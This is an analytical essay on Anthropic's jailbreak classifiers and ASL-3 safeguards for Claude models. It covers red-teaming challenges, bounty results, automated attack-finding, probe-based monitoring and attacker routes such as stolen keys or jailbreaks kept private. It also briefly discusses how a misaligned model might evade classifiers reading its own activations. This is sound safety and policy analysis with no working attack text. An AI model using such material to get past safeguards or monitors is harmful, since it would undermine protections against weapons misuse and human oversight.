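A developer can fix a jailbreak only after noticing it. The experiments assumed that someone would recognize a successful jailbreak after the fact, but an attacker planning a weapon will not report his own. Anthropic's list of deployed ASL-3 safeguards included "a range of rapid response options," a bug bounty, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. These measures would probably catch a method that people share or sell, but could easily miss one that a small group keeps secret.

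Peng and colleagues concede that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do substantial harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the method works might design jailbreaks to evade it.

### From 2025 to 2026: cheaper and harder to break

Further testing exposed a weakness in the 2025 design. Its output classifier read the reply without the request, and testers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious jailbreaks of a system of this type. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and testers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours' work.

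Some of these jailbreaks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. This loss of capability protects the public, but the gap between the two jailbreaks' scores worried the researchers. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability even less.

In the paper, Anthropic researchers changed the design in three ways. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more computation.

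Next they ran two classifiers in sequence, with the first using less compute than the second. The first reads everything and passes on only what it flags as suspicious. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can be oversensitive. In their version, it used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. More efficient models and engineering reduced this further.

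The biggest saving came from reusing work that the guarded model does anyway. As the model processes each token it produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one openly available model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

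During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. They also concentrate the training on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise it would learn to flag the harmless opening sentences that appear in both harmful and harmless replies. In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

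| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in computing, which is correct but uses the most compute-intensive of the four systems as the baseline. Compared with the 2025 design, the final system uses about 29 times less computing. If the older design added about a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1%.

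The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the 2025 design, a smaller improvement than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% rate of false positives with the 0.38% reported in the earlier study, but its own table gives 0.073% for the 2025 design on production traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The final system also has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single discovery, which took 30 hours. If the system were no better than the 2025 design, testers would be expected to find three or four in the same number of attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence of improvement, although Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. Expert red-teamers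 outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company used the original method to relax this restriction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data from it, and retrained the classifier. Diversions of biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no red-teaming figures with the announcement.

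Other researchers at Anthropic were automating attacks on its safeguards. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building a red-teaming method that outperformed the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. It compared the automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers, using eight questions on each of three generations of classifier. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 comparisons and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

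Anthropic designed and judged this contest itself and has promised a fuller account. If the result holds up, defenders can use automated systems to find weaknesses before a launch and retrain the model against them. The result would also mean that months of human testing can miss weaknesses that an automated system finds in two days. Attackers may build such systems too, although outside the company they would have to avoid account bans while running them.

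### Whether the condition caused the work

Documents from the time link much of this research to the release condition. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and their conclusion recommends the classifiers for models that need ASL-3 protections. Peng and colleagues cite both Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments as a motive. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* presents a later bounty as part of several months of work on its ASL-3 safeguards. The timing also fits, since Anthropic dated its planned ASL-3 safeguards October 15, 2024, three months before the classifier paper. But researchers can easily mention company policy in a footnote, and people often find an official reason for work they wanted to do anyway, so these statements may overstate the condition's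 influence.

The most direct testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers "largely because the RSP created pressure to achieve robustness to jailbreaks". He believes Anthropic would not have reached the robustness it did without something very like the RSP.

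In Karnofsky's account, inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to handle complaints about false positives and rule on customers' requests for exemptions. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same safeguards. These tasks fell to busy people in different departments, who did not all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a stated company goal, only some of them would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority, and protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once.

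Anthropic gives the same explanation in its official announcement of the 2026 policy. It had hoped the earlier versions would act as "an internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching models, and it concludes that they did. It says it developed its input and output classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard.

Both accounts appeared on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic replaced some of its hard commitments with public goals that it describes as nonbinding. The new policy depends on public targets driving research even if nobody enforces them, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that they can. Karnofsky shares that interest, but his account is still more credible than a press release because he admits that several things went badly and doubts whether the jailbreak work was worth it.

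He also says that the urgency disappeared when Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4 after the ASL-3 work. People generally took ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed attackers. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and the options seemed to be long shots or gradual improvements. This is close to a natural experiment, because Anthropic had much the same leadership and commercial incentives in both cases, but nobody could see how to meet the ASL-4 requirement in time. The comparison supports the claim that the ASL-3 condition itself had an effect, but it also suggests that such a condition directs research only when the target is specific and within reach.

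The clearest record of staff changing jobs comes from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, though it didn't say how many there were to begin with. The episode doesn't show the ASL-3 condition at work, because cyber abilities did not trigger the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in the 2024 and 2025 policies. Anthropic had made a separate promise when it gave an earlier model to a limited group. At the Fable 5 launch, it recalled that it had hoped to offer all users the same level of ability once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

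That promise had commercial value, since Anthropic could not sell the model widely until the safeguards were ready. In biology, Anthropic chose very broad blocking at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The condition is hard to separate from the commercial motive here, because a rule against releasing an unsafe model advances research when the company badly wants to release the model.

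The two motives favour different kinds of research. The release condition requires a guard to be robust, but not cheap or pleasant to use. Customers and accountants care about cost and ease of use, and their concerns probably explain much of the probe research and the August 2026 update. But without some requirement for robustness, companies would have saved the most money by having no guard. Plausibly, the condition got the classifiers built and commercial pressure made them efficient. That efficiency also helps safety, because a company has less reason to switch off a guard that costs almost nothing to run.

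In the summer of 2026 the US government became a third source of pressure when it forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Anthropic then trained another classifier in under three weeks, accepting more false positives in exchange. It also announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and promised staff and computing for joint research with the government. We can learn little from this about what Anthropic's voluntary policy would have achieved alone.

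There is less evidence about other companies. OpenAI uses a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, followed by one that uses more compute. This weakens the case that only Anthropic's policy could have produced such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would have appeared without a release condition, because OpenAI had one too. A fair comparison would require a company with equally capable models and no release condition, and none of the leading developers fits that description.

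Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing rivals, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though the approaching Seoul summit also gave Google DeepMind a reason to publish one. Anthropic adds that some companies, which it does not name, have introduced classifiers like its own for biological weapons. Testimony comparable to Karnofsky's about hiring or research priorities at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is hard to find. The causal claim is therefore best supported for Anthropic between 2024 and 2025, when the condition probably led the company to build stronger defences against CBRN jailbreaks than it otherwise would have.

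### What the work displaced

More than forty people worked on the 2025 classifier paper. Although many of them contributed only part of their time, that is a large effort on one kind of misuse. Anthropic's safety staff could have spent that time on other problems, such as alignment, which means ensuring that a model does not cause harm of its own accord. Anthropic's roadmap lists alignment and safeguards as separate priorities.

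Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt the classifiers to threats from misaligned models by rewriting the constitution and retraining them. A classifier that reads a model's output and stops it partway through can block harmful text whether the dangerous idea came from the user or the model. *Introducing Safeguards Research Team*, an outside summary of an Anthropic post, lists "low-stakes control mechanisms" among the team's subjects. In this field, control means preventing harm from a model that its developer does not trust.

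Safeguards against jailbreaks do not transfer straightforwardly to misalignment. A human attacker has to work through a model that isn't trying to evade the safeguard, but a misaligned model might be. The probe would also be reading the activations of the model under suspicion. Rapid response works when early failures do little harm, which may not be true of a model that has access to important systems and waits for a good opportunity. The classifiers may still help against misalignment, but the red-teaming described here did not test them for it.

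Karnofsky sees a different benefit, which is organisational and would remain even if nobody reused the classifier code. He writes that Anthropic has been building "muscles" that will help with future defences against misuse, and that it now has proof that a policy can get a whole company to carry out a difficult safety project. A later policy could use the same organisational capacity to address more extreme risks.

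He is also the best-known insider to question whether robustness to these jailbreaks deserved all the energy and priority it received, saying he feels "pretty uncertain" that it did. He notes that the harm in question, novices making chemical and biological weapons with a model's help, is not in the most extreme category of risk. More generally, he worries that rigid policies divert safety-minded staff from what should be their top priorities into compliance. His clearest example is security, where the ASL-3 requirements focused attention on a few measures against theft of model weights. He fears Anthropic may have neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer overall.

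The condition may also have distorted the study of dangerous abilities. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because it created perverse incentives. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

Karnofsky does not go as far as saying that the classifiers took researchers away from misalignment in particular, but Anthropic's record of its own goals is one piece of evidence that they did. In October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had finished the automated jailbreak finder early, it also retired its main alignment goal. It had met several parts of that goal but admitted that it had not tested its arguments for the models' alignment as extensively as it had intended.

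The contrast is weak evidence that work on safeguards displaced alignment research. Counting jailbreaks is much easier than judging when an argument about a model's motives has been tested enough, so the alignment goal might have slipped even with unlimited staff. Anthropic does disclose when it moves people between goals. In May 2026, for example, it postponed part of a long-term security project by four and a half months to put the resources into basic security improvements. It gave no such reason for the shortfall in alignment, and it has not named the teams that lost staff to the Fable 5 safeguards.

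## May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 Deployment Standard for the first time. It did so because it could not show that the model fell below the CBRN threshold, which was enough under its policy even without a finding that the model had crossed it. Anthropic also published a redacted version of its Safeguards Report, so outsiders can check much of the argument that the protections were good enough.

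### Why Anthropic could not rule out the threshold

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor score means the model is clearly below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a good score means it has clearly crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human volunteers, and Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests. The most likely results were therefore that the model was below the threshold or that Anthropic could not tell.

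The most important test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the ordinary internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 63% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the control score, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

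According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less kept the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit. That seems right given the size of the groups, whose average scores had a spread of 13 points either way.

No model could have reached the upper limit, because five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the gap could not exceed 0.75. The trial could therefore raise a doubt about Opus 4 but could not confirm it. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude 4 You*, a reply evidently from someone at Anthropic conceded that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

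The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score under 50% to mean the model had not reached the threshold and a score over 80% to mean it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant in the uplift trial made at least one such error. Anthropic relied on the British and American government institutes for chemical evaluations and ran none itself.

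It is hard to tell how Anthropic got from these results to its decision, a question Ho and Berg raised in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. The reasoning is especially unclear for Sonnet 4, which scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle band that called for further evaluation, yet was released under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic pointed to its lower score in the uplift trial and to Deloitte's view that it was clearly less dangerous than Opus 4. However, the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic was nonetheless the only one of seven developers for which the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial.

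After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and before the tests were finished, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not its policy turned out to require them. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

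Mowshowitz praised the decision. "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in," he wrote, adding that if Anthropic later lowered the protections, that would be the system working as designed. A journalist's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, argued that with this release Anthropic may have abandoned an original promise about ASL-4. Both may be right. Anthropic was cautious with a model it was unsure about, but it had already built the classifiers, so it did not have to show that it would hold back a finished model for lack of safeguards.

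### Biological weapons only

Although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. Anthropic said this was because biological weapons accounted for the vast majority of the risk, and that it was considering whether to extend the classifiers to some of the other weapons.

The outside group FAR.AI soon found, in a six-hour test, what Mowshowitz called a simple universal jailbreak. A commenter on his post, again evidently from inside Anthropic, pointed out that FAR.AI had attacked the model's protection against chemical weapons, where the strongest safeguards did not yet apply.

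This argument is a correct defence of the classifiers but a poor defence of the claim that Anthropic had met the standard, because Anthropic presents the Safeguards Report as covering "CBRN capabilities" in general. For chemical weapons, the model still depended mainly on refusal training, the kind of protection that had let through 86% of the jailbreak attempts in the earlier classifier study. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the standard requires, which Anthropic had to settle before it could argue anything else.

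### How Anthropic read its own standard

Anthropic acknowledges that the standard's requirement of robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse has several reasonable interpretations. It considered setting a numerical target but decided it could not, because nobody has real-world statistics on how often AI helps people make CBRN weapons. It instead interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way of each.

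Anthropic rejected two stricter readings, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones, and the other requiring its safeguards to work every time. Against both, it pointed out that the policy requires rapid repair of jailbreaks, which would make no sense if the policy also required that none ever succeed. It also pointed out that the policy describes its own approach as proportional and iterative. Finally, it recalled that when it made the promise, universal jailbreaks were freely available and almost anyone could use them, and said it had promised to end that situation.

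The argument against requiring perfection is sound, but the policy's red-teaming criterion still requires more than "significant obstacles". Realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. A locked door is a significant obstacle to a burglar, but he may still be more likely than not to get in. Similarly, a system could meet Anthropic's reading, which describes what the company has to build, and still fail the criterion, which depends on how well attackers do.

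Under this reading, the assessment also depends on which paths are likely. To judge this, Anthropic relied on experts from Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and most of the Safeguards Report is about how rarely attackers will have one.

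Anthropic keeps the details of these threat models secret, so outsiders can't check the figure of dozens of queries. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution with biological weapons, but the rest of the argument depends on that figure. Mowshowitz accepted the secrecy but was uneasy about the inference. He asked how a company that can't stop its model from revealing one dangerous fact will stop it from revealing many in sequence. He guessed that the defences would probably hold for now.

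### Six layers

The classifier guards come first. Everything else in the plan exists because Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get past them.

Offline monitoring uses more powerful classifiers to analyze conversations after they happen. Without time limits, these classifiers catch things the real-time safeguards miss, but only after the user has received an answer. They are mainly useful for detecting jailbreaks and measuring how often people find new ones. Anthropic also planned to run them on the accounts of its own paid testers. Since the company knows who is attacking, it can check whether the monitoring detects the attacks.

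In the last round of its bug bounty before launch, which ended on May 18, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for breaking the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On May 22 it moved the program to Opus 4. The Safeguards Report lists rewards from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how universal and how detailed the jailbreak was. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists a maximum of $35,000 as of March 2026, or $700 an hour on the same assumption. Testers attack a free copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, using a set of biological questions that Anthropic gives them. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. The agreement keeps old attacks from circulating, but the public learns the results only from Anthropic.

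The threat-intelligence firms that Anthropic hires look for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially keys belonging to customers whom the classifiers do not restrict. If criminals pay more for a jailbreak than Anthropic does, testers have a reason to sell to them. Anthropic listed black-market prices above its bounties among the signs that it should raise them.

Rapid response is the process of fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic expected to fix many of them by adjusting the classifiers, which can often take 1 to 10 days. Fixing a jailbreak that exposed a basic flaw in the design might take weeks or months. Anthropic would set priorities by how widely known the jailbreak was, how good the resulting answers were, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

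Some organisations with a legitimate need can use the model without the classifiers. Anthropic vets each one manually, checking that it is genuine, has adequate security and has followed the usage policy in the past. Anthropic continues to monitor their use and can switch the classifiers back on.

### What the attacks found

The main evidence came from a public challenge held from February 3 to 10, 2025. Sharma and colleagues invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by their classifiers. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

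Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four answered all eight. Nobody finished during the first five days. By Anthropic's estimate, the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Participants who had answered seven questions spent at least three more hours on the last, so even a nearly complete method needed further work.

Four of the 339 participants succeeded, or about 1.2%. That low rate reflects the participants' patience as much as the strength of the safeguards. Together they spent roughly 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each, so the average participant gave up after a third of the time that the fastest winner needed. The challenge doesn't show how many would have succeeded if they had all kept going for 50 hours, which is what a developer wants to know.

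Anthropic cites the 50 hours as the effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, but it judged only one of the four winning methods to be universal and a second to be borderline. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners got all eight answers by using several individual jailbreaks. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already been disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the earlier bounty, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

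Willison's objection is hard to answer for an attacker working alone, who doesn't care whether he uses one jailbreak or five. Universality matters most when someone publishes a jailbreak, because strangers can then apply it to their own questions. It also matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, as the calculation of failed attempts showed. The two winners with several jailbreaks presumably had many requests blocked, and on the live service they might have lost their accounts as a result.

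Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that the challenge was easier than real misuse, for two reasons. First, a real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it in a laboratory. Second, on the live service, the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and could update its defences, whereas it deliberately changed nothing during the challenge. The first reason is especially strong because successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question.

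Anthropic also lists differences that made the challenge harder than real misuse. Participants faced chemical questions, while the launch classifiers covered biology, and some questions are easier than others to get answered with a jailbreak. The challenge classifiers were larger than the deployed ones and were allowed to block more legitimate requests, so Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust. The best-known figures in the Safeguards Report come from this challenge, which also used a different model from the one released.

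Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks gave worse answers than an unguarded model. It scored each answer by counting the expected details in it and compared the averages:

| Question | Pass mark | Average of passing jailbreak answers | Average of the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
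| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Across all eight questions, the jailbreak answers contain 69% of the detail in total, but on six of the questions their average is within 0.2 of the pass mark. We would expect this if people moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, which Anthropic says is likely a large part of the explanation. The table therefore reflects where Anthropic set the pass marks more than how much detail the attackers could have obtained.

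On question 2, where the pass mark was almost as high as the unguarded model's average, the jailbreak answers scored higher on average than the unguarded model. Anthropic's statement that the unguarded score is "consistently much higher" is wrong here. The comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic, because the jailbreak average excludes failed answers, while the unguarded average includes all answers. Even so, a determined participant who needed nearly all the detail could sometimes get it.

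### Tests of the system at launch

Anthropic had less evidence about the classifiers it was about to deploy, and most of it came from automated tests. Staff made 10,000 test prompts by disguising 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. Staff also replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing.

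The second comparison is more useful because it compares the new classifiers with a system that people had attacked at length. If the older system let through 6.9% of these attacks and the new one 1.7%, the new one let through about a quarter as many. But the attackers had designed those attacks against the older system. Skilled attackers work mostly by adapting, and nobody knows how these attackers would have adapted to the new system.

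Before launch, human testers attacked the new classifiers through the bounty and in other exercises, and found several jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the answers were badly degraded in most cases, "but this has varied", and that it had found effective fixes for all the jailbreaks. Under the 2024 wording, such jailbreaks did not have to stop the release if Anthropic could fix them promptly.

Anthropic therefore had to show that it could repair its safeguards quickly. It divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older half and a newer half. Using the rapid-response method described above, it trained a classifier on model-written variations of the older prompts and tested it on the newer ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

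Dividing the prompts by date is sensible because it imitates a defender who has seen only past attacks. It is still an easier test than a wholly new kind of attack, because all the prompts came from one red-teaming program and testers tend to keep using approaches that nearly work.

The repair also made the classifier wrongly block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reverse the increase by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data. If it couldn't, patching the classifiers every few weeks could make a model less and less useful to biologists.

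### An uplift trial with a working jailbreak

The best evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful is in an appendix. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, and a second group of eight also had a helpful-only model. The remaining eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them.

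The third group, which used the jailbroken model, did no better than the first. The second group, which used the helpful-only model, scored significantly higher than both. If the jailbreak had left the model's abilities intact, the third group should have done about as well as the second.

This test is much better than counting details in answers because it measures what a novice can do with the jailbreak. It also matches the threat that worries Anthropic most, which is an unskilled person using someone else's method. The participants did not have to hide from anyone or find the jailbreak themselves.

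Technical faults and small groups weakened the trial. The faults disrupted the third group's access at first, so Anthropic gave that group an extra day. The faults would have lowered its score and the extra day would have raised it, and we can't tell which mattered more. Each group had only eight people. If individual scores varied as much as they seem to have in the main uplift trial, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, a comparison of two groups that size would miss a true difference of 17 points about a third of the time. Seventeen points is the whole advantage that Sonnet 4 gave its users over the control group. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't rule out a jailbreak that helps somewhat.

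Finally, the trial covered only one jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that others would impair the model as much. The later measurements on Opus 4 support this warning, since one jailbreak lowered its science score much less than another did.

### One day in five to ten

The Safeguards Report describes seven ways someone might get sustained help from the model. Anthropic treats the first as by far the most important, in which the attacker finds a highly effective universal jailbreak through an internet search and uses it. This was easy to do with most other models at the time. For Opus 4, Anthropic predicted that such a jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

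Anthropic does not show how it derived the figure. If each jailbreak circulates for five days before Anthropic fixes it, one day in ten corresponds to a new jailbreak every 50 days, and one day in five to a new one every 25. Both rates seem plausible given how rarely testers found good jailbreaks and how long fixes were likely to take.

An attacker with a 60-day project would have between 6 and 12 days of access under the prediction. If he knows his questions in advance, he needs only one of those days, because Anthropic's threat model involves dozens of queries and a person with a reliable universal jailbreak can ask that many in an afternoon.

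The restriction works better against an attacker who can't plan his questions in advance because each one depends on what just went wrong. Suppose that each jailbreak lasts two days and that new ones appear at regular intervals. If a jailbreak is available one day in ten, an attacker who gets stuck at a random moment will wait about eight days on average before he can ask his next question. If one is available one day in five, he will wait about three. If his project goes wrong ten times, the waiting adds between one and three months. This would discourage many people and give the authorities more time to notice them, but a patient attacker could tolerate the delay.

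Anthropic answers that the figure is an upper estimate. It also argues that the jailbreaks that appear will probably weaken the model, as in the appendix trial, and that an attacker would have to learn a new one each time while avoiding a ban. If jailbreaks were available far more often than predicted, Anthropic says it would very likely notice and would consider burdensome countermeasures. These points are persuasive together, but the argument then depends on all of them, and the prediction about availability would not keep the risk low by itself.

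The prediction that jailbreaks would be available one day in five to ten is valuable because it can be tested. It is the closest thing in the document to a number for checking Anthropic's later performance, though outsiders could check it only if Anthropic published how often jailbreaks were available. To meet the policy's monitoring criterion, Anthropic also listed things it would watch, such as the number of active bounty hunters and the price of jailbreaks on black markets, but mostly did not say what level would be too high. If any of these changed enough to weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

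### Attackers with other means

Anthropic considers the other six routes unlikely. An attacker might find a universal jailbreak himself, or buy one that isn't public. He might pose as a trusted customer or steal such a customer's access key. He might steal the model's weights, or use a copy that someone else had stolen and made available. Or he might learn what he needs by asking questions that each look harmless.

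The first of these deserves more attention than Anthropic gives it. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, a small part of a project that lasts for months. Anthropic replies that an attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before the bounty hunters or anyone else looking for one, because the company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. But the bounty hunters help only if they find the same weakness, or one similar enough that the same repair fixes both, so an attacker with an unusual method could keep using it for a long time.

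The attacker's lack of skill probably protects the public here. The 50-hour figure comes from skilled jailbreakers who had a grader to tell them when they were succeeding and ran no risk of a ban. Someone with a basic technical education and no grader would need much longer, and might never know that they had succeeded. A group with one good jailbreaker and one good biologist is more worrying, although the biologist would need the model less.

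Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to block attempts to get dangerous help through questions that look harmless, but the Safeguards Report includes no separate test of whether they do.

Anthropic provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis because it reasoned that anyone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. That reasoning is in tension with the uplift trial that helped trigger ASL-3. The trial gave people two days at most, and in that time those with Opus 4 raised their scores from 25% to 63%. Anthropic thus used a short interaction to measure the danger but set short interactions aside when it judged the safeguards. An attacker with 6 to 12 days of access could repeat the trial's tasks several times.

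The best reply is that all the participants' plans contained critical failures. Two days with the model may produce only a plan that scores 63% and doesn't work, and correcting it may take the weeks of guidance that Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic added that its classifiers also try to block short interactions, so there is still some protection against them, though it is weaker.

### The cost to biologists

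Ordinary users seem to have barely noticed the classifiers. Soon after the launch, Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for examples of harmless requests they had blocked, and received only a few. He compared the first to joking about a bomb in an airport security line. The second came from someone reading scientific documents, which Mowshowitz considered a potentially real problem. He estimated that the classifiers required around 1% more compute. A commenter thought 4% more likely, and perhaps 10%, based on the compute used by the earlier classifiers and the higher price of Opus 4.

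Anthropic's test results are more informative about the effect on biologists than a handful of Twitter replies, because biologists make up a small share of Claude's users and of Mowshowitz's readers. To check that the classifiers' coverage was broad enough, staff ran them on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that excludes some clearly hazardous material. The classifiers blocked the question or the answer in 72.3% of cases, which Anthropic counted as good coverage. A virologist with practical questions of the same sort would find that the model refuses to help nearly three times out of four.

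Such a person could switch to Sonnet 4, which ran without the new classifiers but was weaker in biology, or apply for an exemption. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations that it already had a relationship with and that could pass its security checks, so a large drug company would have qualified much more easily than a doctoral student working alone.

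## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others apply the condition

On July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but treated it as High because earlier models were already close and a series of seemingly minor improvements can take a model past a threshold.

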